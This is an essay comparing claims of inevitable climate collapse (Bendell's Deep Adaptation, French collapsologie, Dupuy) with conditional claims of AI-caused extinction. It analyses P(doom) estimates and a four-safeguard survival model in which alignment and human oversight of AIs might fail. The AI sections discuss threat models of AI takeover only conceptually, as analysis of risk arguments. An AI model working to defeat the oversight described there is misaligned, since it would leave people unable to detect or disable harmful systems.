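# Inevitable and conditional claims of catastrophe: climate collapse and AI doom compared

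## What it means to call a catastrophe inevitable, likely or conditional

Some people who write about climate change believe it is too late to prevent the collapse of modern societies. Some people who study artificial intelligence expect it to kill everyone. Critics call both groups "doomers", but their wording shows that they make different kinds of claim. In his paper *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, told readers to expect an "inevitable near-term societal collapse" due to climate change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost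 every mental task.

Bendell's phrase is unconditional, but he leaves open when collapse will happen, how bad it will be and for whom. In a later article, *12 reasons why people refuse to address the idea*, he asks readers to imagine collapse within ten years, but says he is using that figure for discussion and not as a prediction. He defines collapse as an "uneven ending" of people's normal means of sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning, which leaves its severity and distribution open. Yudkowsky and Soares are definite about severity, writing that "everyone dies", but they leave open whether this happens at all, because somebody has to build the machine first.

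Bendell makes an *unconditional claim*, that the outcome will happen whatever people now do. A *conditional claim* is that an outcome will happen if a stated condition holds. In *The Problem*, MIRI's staff make a conditional claim. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This is narrower than the claim in the book's title. They think there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects they describe, but treat this as a long-term hope.

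Warnings that begin with "unless" are also conditionals. "Unless governments stop this, everyone will die" means that if governments do not stop it, everyone will die. Someone can say this with total conviction without predicting that everyone will die. The speaker also hasn't promised that stopping it would be enough, just as "Unless you pay the rent, your landlord will evict you" doesn't guarantee that tenants who pay won't be evicted.

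A third term, *default outcome*, means what someone expects to happen if nobody changes course. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development, and its research leaders put the chance at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses the term slightly differently, calling loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI's claim assumes that governments don't act, while the summary's assumes that the machine is built and describes what follows. The meaning of "default" therefore depends on which course the speaker holds fixed. Climate scientists are used to making such assumptions explicit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in its *Annex I Glossary*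 as a plausible account of the future that rests on stated assumptions, and warns that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A high-emissions scenario that ends in catastrophe is therefore a conditional claim supported by extensive calculation.

### Very likely and inevitable

"Inevitable" is a stronger claim than "very likely", since a 95% chance of catastrophe leaves a 5% chance of avoiding it. But the more important difference here is what the two claims imply about action. Suppose P(X | a) is the probability of a catastrophe X if people take action a. Calling X inevitable means that this probability is 1 for every action open to them. Calling X very likely usually means giving a single probability, averaged over the actions people might take. That probability can be high even when some available action would bring the risk close to zero, if the forecaster doubts that anyone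 will take it. For example, a doctor may be nearly certain that a patient will ruin his lungs because she is nearly certain that he will keep smoking.

People can also be powerless to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. If an asteroid had a one in a hundred chance of striking the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the strike would be unlikely but entirely outside human control. *Fatalism* is the belief that one's actions make no difference to the outcome that matters, so it concerns whether action can change the probability of that outcome, not how high the probability is.

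Bendell's wording moves between these positions. The original abstract of *Deep adaptation* (2018) referred to "an inevitable near term social collapse" without qualification, and gave the paper's premise as the view that such collapse "is now inevitable". In the 2020 revision he put "what I believe to be" before the first phrase, added that the paper does not prove inevitability, and changed the premise to collapse being "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". Of these three terms, only "inevitable" makes an unconditional claim. A likely collapse might not happen, and people may be able to halt one that is already unfolding. But the body of the revised paper still takes "the inevitability of societal collapse" as its starting point, so it seems fair to treat inevitability as his position and the softer wording as a way to include others who share his agenda.

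The terms *irreversible* and *lock-in* are easily confused with inevitability. The IPCC calls a changed state *irreversible* on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. Such a change may still be preventable before it happens. Extinction, for example, cannot be undone, but that does not make it inevitable. The IPCC also uses *lock-in* for a future that past developments have "determined or constrained". Comparing claims of doom requires a stricter sense, in which an outcome is *locked in* only if past causes have fixed it, rather than merely constrained it, so that no available action can prevent it.

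### What goes into a P(doom)

*AI doom* means human extinction, or a comparable permanent catastrophe, caused by AI. People in AI debates often exchange their P(doom), the overall probability they each give to this happening. AISafety.info, an educational site written by specialists and volunteers, warns in *What is "p(doom)"?* that the word "doom" is misleading, because the figure is the probability that a catastrophe will happen, not that one is inevitable. It is also a subjective probability, a measure of the speaker's own uncertainty, like giving a sports team a 20% chance against a side it has never played.

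The overall probability has two parts. Either someone builds an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity or nobody does, so the total is the chance of doom by way of building plus the chance of doom without it. Assume that there is no AI doom if nobody builds such a system. The second term is then zero, which leaves:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built)

The assumption is safe only if "built" covers everything dangerous. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AIs of roughly human ability might threaten humanity if they controlled weapons systems and large parts of the economy, even if none of them were superintelligent.

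Their paper splits the two factors further. Humanity survives if any of four safeguards holds: the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau"), humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"), powerful AIs have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people can reliably detect and disable AIs that would destroy it (oversight). Each safeguard's probability of working assumes that the earlier ones have failed. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure. The first two safeguards determine P(built) and the last two determine P(doom if built). Multiplying out the philosophers' figures for five imaginary forecasters produces the following results.

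| Forecaster in Cappelen and colleagues | P(built) | P(doom if built) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Modest disagreements about each safeguard compound into an enormous one about the total, so the pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Very different figures in the two columns before the last can also produce the same result in the last. A forecaster who swapped the alignment fan's factors, to 30% and 72%, would get the same 21.6% while believing that AI is far less likely to arrive and far more dangerous.

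Even both factors together do not show which of them the speaker thinks people can change. The cultural plateau fan gives a ban a 30% chance of working if the science proves feasible, and this forecast of human conduct is already included in the 47.9%. Someone else might reach the same P(built) while thinking that no campaign or treaty could change it. If both state only their totals, the listener hears agreement and misses a deep dispute about what to do. At the extreme, a person who is sure that somebody will build superintelligence with present methods whatever anyone does, and who also accepts MIRI's conditional, is making an unconditional claim of doom. That claim depends on the first factor, which people also dispute. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that the arrival of superintelligence is not inevitable, and blames much bad discussion on the belief that it is.

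Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom). In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that people who give the same figure may have "wildly different models". He wants "action-conditional doom" instead, a probability of doom for each thing people might do. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post itself recommends at least giving separate probabilities for doom if developers build superintelligence soon with present techniques and for doom all things considered.

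Readers of the post raised reasonable objections. One points out that developers will use whatever techniques they have by then, so a figure tied to present techniques may overstate the danger, and people will quote it as a forecast anyway. Another asks whether Yudkowsky means the policy of a regulator, a treaty, or the people running the laboratories. A third thinks it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. None of these objections makes the bare number a good guide to action, but they suggest that it will be hard to replace it with one better question.

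Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) makes a related complaint that the concept of a probability of doom is badly misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. According to AISafety.info, he thinks people in the AI industry use it fatalistically, as though the probability were fixed. A figure such as "20%" invites that reading because it sounds like a property of the world, such as the chance of rain, although the arithmetic doesn't require it.

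This mattered less when the figures circulated among specialists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped bring them to millions of people in September 2026. Those people found estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. People often quote such figures without their conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes, has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, of a risk above 50%, without a deadline. He doesn't say in either quotation what he assumes governments will do.

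### Who counts as a doomer

In climate debates, "doomism" usually refers to a fairly definite belief, which Szumer (2021) describes in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* as the conviction that it is now too late to prevent civilisation from collapsing. This claim is unconditional, and Szumer reports that climate activists now treat it as an enemy. The policy analyst Ketan Joshi calls it the new denialism, and the climate scientist Michael Mann devotes a chapter of a book to attacking it.

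In AI debates the word is much looser. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can earn someone the name:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies hold this view, and the explainer cites as evidence a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that calls for making the risk a global priority.
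- AI-caused extinction is highly probable. People who think this, among them Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, generally expect prevention to fail and still think it worth trying.
- AI-caused extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. The explainer notes that this sense is common in debates about climate change and uncommon in those about AI.

Readers who know the word "doomer" from climate debates will tend to assume that when a newspaper calls someone an AI doomer, it means the person thinks catastrophe is inevitable. They will usually be wrong. Hinton, for example, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls for reducing the risk and would make little sense from someone who thought that impossible. The word is used loosely in climate debates too, since Bendell's movement includes people who think collapse is only likely.

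### Collapse, extinction and the responses to each

The two debates also concern different outcomes. *Societal collapse* is the breakdown of the systems that supply food, shelter, security and order, which some or many people survive, while extinction leaves no survivors. Resilience's *Deep adaptation, post-sustainability and the possibility of societal collapse* (2019) quotes Bendell's phrase "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", in which he is certain only about the mildest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about extinction.

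Collapse can be faster or slower, more or less deadly, and deeper in some countries than in others, so someone who accepts that it is inevitable can still care a great deal about what form it takes. Extinction has no milder version to aim for. AI doom is a slightly broader category than extinction, and writers define it differently. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction, and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, as failures to survive. They do not count a future in which AIs hold political control but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. A narrower definition of doom gives a lower P(doom), which is another reason to check which outcomes an estimate includes.

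*Prevention* is action to stop a catastrophe from happening. For climate change this is mainly *mitigation*, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air to limit warming. In AI debates "mitigation" has a broader sense. The phrase "mitigating the risk of extinction" in the Center for AI Safety's statement means making extinction less likely, which is prevention. Prevention can lower either factor of the formula, by keeping anyone from building the dangerous system or by making it safe if someone does. *Alignment* is a way of making it safe, by making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

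*Adaptation* is action to reduce the harm from a change that people take as given, such as building flood defences against a rising sea. Bendell argues that ordinary work on climate adaptation aims to maintain present societies through manageable disturbances, whereas his "deep adaptation" agenda starts from their collapse. The IPCC recognises that adaptation has limits. A limit is *hard* where no adaptive action could avoid intolerable risks, and *soft* where options may exist but are not currently available. A collapse can pass the hard limit for one town while people in another can still do a good deal to adapt. Nobody can adapt after extinction, so any action that helps has to come beforehand and make extinction less likely.

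## Deep Adaptation: societal collapse as the starting point

Bendell wrote *Deep Adaptation* for people in his own profession. For about two decades he had argued that businesses could help fix environmental problems, and in 2017 he took leave from his university to read the climate science he had been putting off. In an interview with the online magazine Grist, he called his earlier work "all a bit deluded". He submitted the paper to an academic journal on sustainability and accounting, whose reviewers asked for major changes. One complained that he presented inevitable collapse "as if that was a factual statement". Bendell told the editor he could not make the changes, and in July 2018 he released the paper through his own institute at the University of Cumbria.

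### How the 2018 paper reaches its conclusion

Bendell began with the claim that climate change had become *non-linear*, meaning that its effects were accelerating and no longer tracked the rate at which people emit greenhouse gases. The cause would be feedbacks, in which warming sets off processes that produce more warming. Much of his evidence concerned the Arctic, where melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs sunlight the ice would have reflected. The area of September sea ice had been shrinking by 13.2% per decade since 1980. He cited a calculation that the lost ice had already added warming equal to a quarter of that caused by carbon dioxide over the previous 30 years. Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, expected an ice-free Arctic summer within a few years and thought it would increase the warming from human carbon dioxide by half.

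The other feedback involves methane, a powerful greenhouse gas released by thawing permafrost and also frozen under the Arctic seabed. Its concentration in the air rose by about 0.5 parts per billion a year early in the century, and by 10 in both 2014 and 2015. A scientific review had found no evidence for a sudden, catastrophic release from the seabed in the near future. Bendell answered that few sensors measure methane at sea, and called the reviewers' position inconclusive. But missing measurements leave such a release possible without showing that it is likely. Scientists within the climate movement reject his reading of the science altogether, for example in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Scientists' Warning, 2020).

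He then argued that people would not bring the process under control. By his account, the world could burn about 270 billion tonnes of carbon after 2013 and still probably stay below 2°C of warming. At 11 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last about 25 years, but economies change slowly and emissions had just risen by 2% in 2017. Machines that remove carbon from the air would have to be scaled up two-million-fold within two years. He was more hopeful about farming, calculating that changing how animals graze on a tenth of the world's pasture and fodder land could absorb a quarter of current emissions. But he thought warming that was already unavoidable would damage the ecosystems meant to absorb the carbon.

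Bendell also cited projections that by the end of the century China's yields would fall by about 36% for rice, 18% for wheat and 45% for maize, and that India's wheat yield would drop by 6–23% in the 2050s. Most of these grave losses are projected for decades after the "near term" of his conclusion. His claim that agriculture would suffer massively within twenty years relied instead on polar temperatures and recent changes in the weather.

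The last step in Bendell's argument, from hunger to social breakdown, is the shortest. He wrote that climate change would bring "starvation, destruction, migration, disease and war" in his readers' own lives. He told them they would lose electricity and running water, depend on neighbours for food, and fear a violent death before they starved. He said little about how one of these things leads to the next. In *Because it's not a drill* (2019), a paper for the European Commission, he stated the link more directly, attributing collapse to the cascading effects of widespread and repeated harvest failures.

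Collapse is inevitable only if people can no longer limit climate change enough and societies cannot cope with what follows. Bendell dismissed the belief that people could solve climate change or, failing that, live with it, but nearly all his evidence concerns whether they can still limit it. He hardly addressed whether imports, rationing, new crops or a different kind of economy could keep a country fed through a run of bad harvests, which is largely a question for social science. In notes he published on his critics in 2020, Bendell denied that his conclusion depended on the ice and methane feedbacks, but he accepted that the paper was weak in not defining collapse and not explaining why human systems could not change fast enough.

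### What the 2020 revision changed

Besides recasting inevitability in the abstract as his own belief, Bendell made similar changes throughout the text.

| Subject | 2018 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change to come | "uncontrollable" | "probably uncontrollable" |
| Wadhams's estimate of Arctic warming | makes the IPCC's calculations redundant | would do so "if correct" |
| What analysts are concluding | that collapse "is inevitable" | some conclude that it is "likely, inevitable, or already occurring" |
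| What is new about the paper | it concludes that collapse is inevitable in the near term | it concludes that collapse should be "a central concern for everyone" |
| Definition of collapse | none | an "uneven ending" of normal life |

In the first row, climate change is only "probably" uncontrollable, so an argument that depends on this claim cannot show that collapse is certain. In the revision, Bendell said he had other grounds. He described inevitability as his "personal conclusion" from a not yet published overview of social, economic, political and cultural factors.

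In *Debating The Pros And Cons Of Deep Adaptation?* (2020), Bendell says that the original paper made clear that its conclusion was a personal view, and that only the abstract obscured this. He is half right, since one sentence in the 2018 text does put the conclusion in personal terms, but he announced the paper at the time as one "concluding that climate-induced collapse is now inevitable". He also misremembers the premise of his agenda. In his notes on his critics, he says that belief in inevitability was never a requirement, and quotes the original as resting on the view that collapse is "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". That wording comes from the revision and replaced "now inevitable" in the 2018 text.

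Bendell softened only some of his claims. The new edition draws on a 2019 study of *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own, to argue that nine of them already show signs of activity. Bendell wrote that it would now be "credible not extreme" to think that runaway climate change may have started.

### "Chosen to interpret"

Both editions of "Deep Adaptation" contain Bendell's formula "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". He doesn't define catastrophe, but he associates it with people who expect a breakdown too chaotic for anyone to plan a tolerable way of life afterwards. His support for "possible extinction" is shaky. In the revised paper, he reports that two climate scientists put the chance of human extinction this century at 20%, but his announcement of the revision gives 1 in 20, or 5%.

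Before giving the formula, Bendell writes that people he talks to pick a scenario and a probability to suit the story they are "choosing to live with", rather than because of what the data suggest. He says that nobody is immune to this and that he has himself "chosen to interpret the information" as indicating inevitable collapse. According to a critic's reply on Resilience, Bendell wrote in their exchange that calling collapse inevitable was "closer to my felt reality" than calling it likely.

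It is unclear whether Bendell is making a forecast or only reporting how the future feels to him. If it is a forecast, he should give readers the social analysis on which he says it depends, which they could not check in 2020. If he is reporting a feeling, he can hardly be mistaken, but nobody else has a reason to agree. The critic accepts that Bendell is entitled to follow his instincts but objects to his presenting the result as a scientific conclusion. He also argues that the difference between 99% and 100% matters, because someone who thinks the future is unpredictable will approach it quite differently from someone who thinks it is settled.

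On a more modest reading, collapse is a working assumption, and the paper is about what would follow from it. This fits much of what Bendell does with the idea. In his introduction, he asks readers to consider "what if" his analysis is true. A town can be right to plan for a flood without believing that one is certain, even if the flood never comes. The movement asks for no more than this, since people who think collapse merely likely have reason enough to prepare. This reading seems right for the movement, but it doesn't describe Bendell's own view, since he wrote in the same 2020 notes that he still thought collapse inevitable.

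### The four Rs

Bendell told the journal's editor that one reviewer had misunderstood him by calling deep adaptation an "effective response" to climate change, because he believes there is no effective response. The agenda is a set of questions for people who want to reduce harm in a situation they cannot fix. There were three questions in 2018, and Bendell added a fourth, on reconciliation, to the paper in 2020.

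- Resilience asks what people most want to keep, and how. He borrows the term from psychology, where a person may recover from a loss by changing priorities and need not return to the way things were. His question about how small communities could make drugs such as aspirin seems to belong here.
- Relinquishment asks what people need to let go of so as not to make matters worse. Withdrawing from coastlines is one of his examples, and shutting down vulnerable industrial plants is another.
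- Restoration asks what people could bring back to help them. He suggests diets that follow the seasons, rewilded landscapes and forms of play that need no electronics.
- Reconciliation asks with what and whom people can make peace as they face their own mortality. The paper has no practical example, but his way of handling fear would serve as one. He told Grist that when panic returns he now greets it as a familiar companion.

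The framework, apart from reconciliation, is older than the claim that collapse is inevitable. Bendell proposed it in a lecture two years before the paper appeared, and in 2017 an environmental trust in Peterborough, England, used it to organise a festival, with a whole day on relinquishment. People evidently found the questions useful before he published any conclusion that collapse was certain, which is some evidence that the agenda does not need that conclusion.

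### Why he still wants emissions cuts

Bendell still supports mitigation. In both editions he calls it "essential" to maintain and scale up efforts to cut emissions, and says that ambitious work on cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air is "more critical than ever". He also compares the steps taken so far to walking up a landslide that has already begun.

Bendell argues for continuing to cut emissions because nobody can fully know where the point of no return lies until after passing it. This is a sensible reason, but it is hard to reconcile with certainty about collapse. If the point of no return may still lie ahead, collapse may still be preventable. His formula suggests a better reason, since it calls only collapse inevitable, and lower emissions could still make catastrophe and extinction less likely. Bendell says something similar in announcing the revision, where he treats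 the possibility of extinction as an additional reason for bold action on climate and recommends pursuing deep adaptation alongside carbon cuts.

Bendell does reject reforming existing business and development practice, saying the situation has made such reform redundant. He has also defended one of the movement's Facebook groups for not welcoming posts on mitigation or the science of collapse, on the grounds that many mitigation groups don't want posts about adaptation. Whether this division of labour reduces support for prevention is a separate, empirical question.

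### The movement and its reception

By Bendell's count, people downloaded the paper more than a million times. He received 300 emails from strangers within a month of its release, without any publicity. In 2019 he founded the Deep Adaptation Forum so that such people could find and support one another, and he later left it to volunteers. Grist reports groups in countries including India, Hungary and Chile. The Hungarian group is the largest, with more than 25,000 members on Facebook and meetings in 16 places. Nobody seems to have a reliable total, and joining a Facebook group is weak evidence of commitment. When critics in 2020 accused the movement of harming climate activism, Bendell replied that it was "a small community".

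Much of the groups' work is emotional support, but the Hungarian group has also offered classes in self-defence and permaculture, a way of growing food that imitates natural ecosystems. When India locked down during the COVID-19 pandemic, members in Auroville helped migrant construction workers stranded nearby. Other readers of the paper left their jobs to join Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that blocked roads to demand faster emissions cuts. This surprised Bendell, who had not thought that getting arrested for carbon cuts was the obvious response. In *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022), Bendell denies that the emphasis on psychology displaces politics, and points to a public letter in which more than 200 scholars who expect disruption and collapse condemned corporate influence on climate policy. The letter shows that at least some academics combine an expectation of collapse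 with activism.

Not everyone who works with these groups thinks they always help. Maya Frost, a consultant who helps people grieving over the state of the world, told Grist that some of her clients were starting to feel better until another weekly conversation about collapse left them devastated. Bendell has come to share part of this worry. In a post reproduced on the same page as *The Deep Adaptation Framework* (2026), he warns members of such communities that becoming attached to narratives about collapse may suppress service and creativity.

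Experts also disagreed about Bendell. His *A life changed by collapse (mine)* (2024) quotes two of them on *Deep Adaptation: Navigating the Realities of Climate Chaos*, the anthology he edited with the philosopher Rupert Read in 2021. The climatologist Will Steffen thought the framework was a helpful way to seek a transformation of society after collapse. Michael Mann called Bendell's conclusions "wrong on the science and impacts".

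People who forecast disaster from AI seem to Bendell to face less hostility than he has. He mentions a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, which he knew from a BBC article. It predicted superintelligence by 2027 and human extinction, or something like it, within five years. He had not seen the forecasters receive "the kind of aggro" he had received since 2018, and he wonders whether films about killer robots have made people used to the idea. But he also says that the forecast might alert people in time to prevent the worst. That may be the better explanation, because readers can take such a forecast as a warning to act on, whereas Bendell had told environmentalists that what they were working to prevent was going to happen anyway.

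### A collapse that has already begun

In April 2023 Bendell published an article titled *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable…* (2023), explaining that he had been wrong because collapse "had already begun" when he reached that conclusion. In his book *Breaking Together* (2023), published a month later, he argues a much broader case than in the Deep Adaptation paper. He devotes separate chapters to the breakdown of economies, money, energy, the biosphere, the climate and food supplies before turning to society as a whole. He now treats climate change as one of several causes of collapse, and one that accelerates the others.

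Bendell's evidence also changed. In 2018 he used physical trends to argue that a breakdown was coming, while the book points to measures of quality of life, which had risen for years before levelling off or falling in many countries. In *Breaking Together for free and my launch speech* (2023), he dated the decline to before 2015 and said that most modern societies were in the early stages of collapse while "continuing to function on the surface". In Darby's *Conversation with Jem Bendell, part 1*, he agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that he now saw collapse as a process already under way and no longer as an event.

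Bendell first claimed that collapse was coming, and later that it had begun. He has also come to describe a slower collapse. In the book, he predicted that industrial consumer lifestyles would probably vanish from most countries by the end of the decade, but he told Grist in 2026 that he regretted giving a time frame. In *'What do we value most?'* (2026), he writes that the collapse "may take a long time to unfold" and that most people will experience it as a rising cost of living. He also completes his framework with two more Rs, reclamation (taking back parts of life from dominant systems) and regeneration (nurturing what people love).

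A claim about the rising cost of living is much milder than one about dry taps and the fear of murder, and is easier to defend. Historians offer some support for a slow collapse. According to Grist, civilisations usually fall over decades or centuries. It quotes Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, as writing in *Goliath's Curse* that a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed the fall of Rome. But Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, defines collapse as a massive and abrupt fall in population, and sees no sign from the climate that one is imminent. He also asks when a gradual migration away from the American coast would count as collapse rather than successful adaptation.

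Bendell answers that a collapse is defined by whether the losses are irrecoverable, not by their speed. Anyone can check whether living standards have fallen since 2015, but no measurement up to 2026 can show that they will never recover. He acknowledges that some indicators have improved slightly over the past two years in much of Africa and Latin America, but expects the decline there to resume. Under his definition, a decline that people later reversed would not have been a collapse. Saying that collapse has begun is therefore still a prediction that nothing people do will restore what they have lost, although it leaves open how much more they will lose.

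## Collapsologie and Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

In 2015, three years before Bendell released his paper, the independent researchers Pablo Servigne, an agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). They coined the word *collapsologie* for the study of the collapse of industrial civilisation and what could come after it. The book had sold over 100,000 copies by 2021, according to Knobloch (2023), in *L'auteur effondriste*. In a 2019 poll that Knobloch cites, 65% of French people agreed at least somewhat that civilisation as they knew it would collapse in the years ahead.

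Servigne and Stevens drew on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had argued since 2002 that people should treat a future catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it. But Dupuy accuses the collapsologists of a kind of certainty that leads to fatalism.

### Limits, lock-in and interconnection

Servigne and Stevens define collapse as a cascade of ecological shocks that leaves people unable to meet their needs for water, food, energy, shelter, health care and transport. Fadil and Constantinidis (2023) follow their argument chapter by chapter in a review of the book. The argument starts from exponential growth in population, economic output, energy use and greenhouse gases. Servigne and Stevens compare industrial civilisation to a car that keeps accelerating. In their account, the driver still had time to turn towards sustainable development in the 1970s. By the 1990s people were using resources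 faster than nature could renew them, and the car has kept accelerating since.

Some of the limits ahead are physical stocks that nobody can exceed, and oil is the main example. Servigne and Stevens date the peak of conventional oil production to 2006, and argue that neither renewable energy nor the remaining reserves can make up for the decline, partly because producing energy takes more and more energy. If one unit of energy yields 20, 95% of the output is left for other uses, but if it yields only two, half is left. Other limits are tipping points in ecosystems and the climate, which people can cross without noticing. For these, they rely on a 2009 study in *Nature* that proposed nine "planetary boundaries", including limits on climate change and biodiversity loss.

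Servigne and Stevens think societies fail to turn away from these limits because of "sociotechnical lock-in", in which dominant technologies keep better ones out. They believe some forms of ecological farming can outperform industrial agriculture while preserving the soil. But large firms profit from the present system, new methods may not fit the infrastructure, and people are attached to their habits. None of this makes collapse strictly *locked in*, and Servigne and Stevens recommend nurturing alternatives at the margins.

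Servigne and Stevens finish their argument by explaining how a local failure could become a general one. Banks, supply chains, power grids and telecommunications depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest. In 2011, for example, floods in Thailand disrupted production around the world. They add that highly connected, uniform networks can seem to withstand shocks for a long time and then fail all at once, whereas varied networks made of separate modules adjust without collapsing. If they are right, the world economy's survival of past shocks is only weak evidence that it will survive the next one.

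### How certain they are

Servigne and Stevens chose "can" for their title, and Bonnet, in *Introduction à la collapsologie*, thinks their book can be read either as exploring a possible scenario or as predicting a near and inescapable future. He thinks Servigne and Stevens meant it as a prediction, but recommends reading it as an exploration. Knobloch also writes that collapsologists call collapse inevitable, but he notes that Servigne and Stevens distrust precise forecasts and expect a complex series of events rather than a sudden and total end. They seem nearly sure that collapse will happen, but much less sure when it will happen or what form it will take.

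Their evidence supports a weaker, conditional claim. They rely heavily on World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The model produces a general collapse unless people stabilise the population, hold industrial output to slightly above its level in 2000, and use technology to cut pollution and soil erosion. Servigne and Stevens say that none of these things has happened and that the window for avoiding a global collapse gets smaller every year, which implies that it is still open. According to Bonnet, they don't believe at all that political mobilisation can avert collapse, because people have known for about forty years that their course was unsustainable and have chosen to make it worse. That forecast of how people will behave may well be right, but it doesn't show that they cannot act differently.

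Theys, in *Prospective, catastrophe et collapsologie*, points to a more technical weakness. The collapse that World3 shows around 2030 depends partly on the assumption that once people have used half of the non-renewable resources, the share of capital needed to extract the rest rises very fast, leaving less for industry. Theys thinks the collapsologists should at least have told readers that this threshold is open to debate. He also accuses them of not mentioning that past collapses were slow.

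Servigne and Stevens say openly that collapsologie rests on reason and intuition, as well as on recognised scientific work. They rely on intuition most when they discuss prediction. Since nobody can foresee when a complex system will fail, they want people to stop trying to control events and to experiment instead, guided by intuition informed by solid knowledge. This is reasonable advice for acting under uncertainty, and experienced farmers and doctors do much the same. But intuition is poor evidence that collapse will happen, because nobody else can check it. Treillet (2020), in *La collapsologie, une impasse réactionnaire*, complains that in practice collapsologists use intuition wherever they lack logic or data.

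Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister and another prominent collapsologist, is firmer. In a 2017 article for the newspaper *Libération*, he called collapse possible from 2020, probable by 2025 and certain by around 2030, so readers will be able to check his prediction.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy set out his proposal, *enlightened doomsaying*, in a book he wrote in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many governments accept the *precautionary principle*. In the version Dupuy quotes from the European Union's Maastricht Treaty, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage. The principle rests on the assumption that people hesitate because they don't know enough. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy argues that they often do know but cannot believe what they know.

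Dupuy's example is climate change. When he was writing, scientists expected between two and six degrees of warming by the end of the century, and half of that uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions. Dupuy finds it absurd to suggest that people fail to act because they don't know how they are going to act. He compares their failure to believe in climate catastrophe with the refusal of many European Jews, until the end, to believe in the extermination camps. Primo Levi, trying to understand that refusal, quoted an old German saying that things which are not morally possible cannot exist.

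In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy traces the problem to how people think about time. They believe they have free will, so they think of the future as a tree whose branches are all still possible. On this view, a statement about what somebody will freely do tomorrow is neither true nor false today. Dupuy thinks people then come to treat the future as unreal, with nothing in it to fear. Since some branches avoid the catastrophe, people can always suppose they are on one of them.

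Dupuy has also described a case in which false confidence is rational. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor crossing a stretch of water in permanent fog. The water may be a pond, a lake or an ocean, and the longer the sailor goes without seeing the far shore, the more reason he has to think it is an ocean. If the probability that the water is wider than x falls in proportion to 1/x², then after ten days without sight of land he should expect ten more, and after a hundred days, a hundred more. He is most confident that the shore is far away just before it appears. Dupuy thinks financial bubbles and faith in technology work like this, and that optimists ought to be catastrophists for that reason. The fable fits climate change less well, because scientists can measure the warming as it happens.

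There are also more ordinary explanations than Dupuy's. People might fully believe in a catastrophe and still do little about it, because they would bear the burden of acting now while others would get most of the benefit. A new way of thinking about time would not remove that obstacle.

### Jonah and the prophecy that defeats itself

Dupuy's remedy is to make the catastrophe feel real before it happens. He takes his model from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who retold the story of Noah. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a relative. When a crowd asks him who is dead, he says that they are, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

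The paradox is that the carpenter offers to help because he believes the prophecy, but his help is meant to make it untrue. Dupuy finds the same difficulty in the biblical story of Jonah. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. In Dupuy's reading, Jonah runs away because he foresees that the people will repent and God will spare them, which will make him a false prophet. After a time inside a great fish, he delivers the message, the people repent, and God spares the city.

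Let R(x) be what happens after a prophet announces x. The prophecy comes true only if R(x) = x. Jonah announced Nineveh's destruction and the city survived, so R(destruction) = survival. Suppose that if he had promised survival, the people would have seen no reason to repent and God would have destroyed them. Then R(survival) = destruction. Neither announcement comes true, so Jonah cannot honestly predict either outcome.

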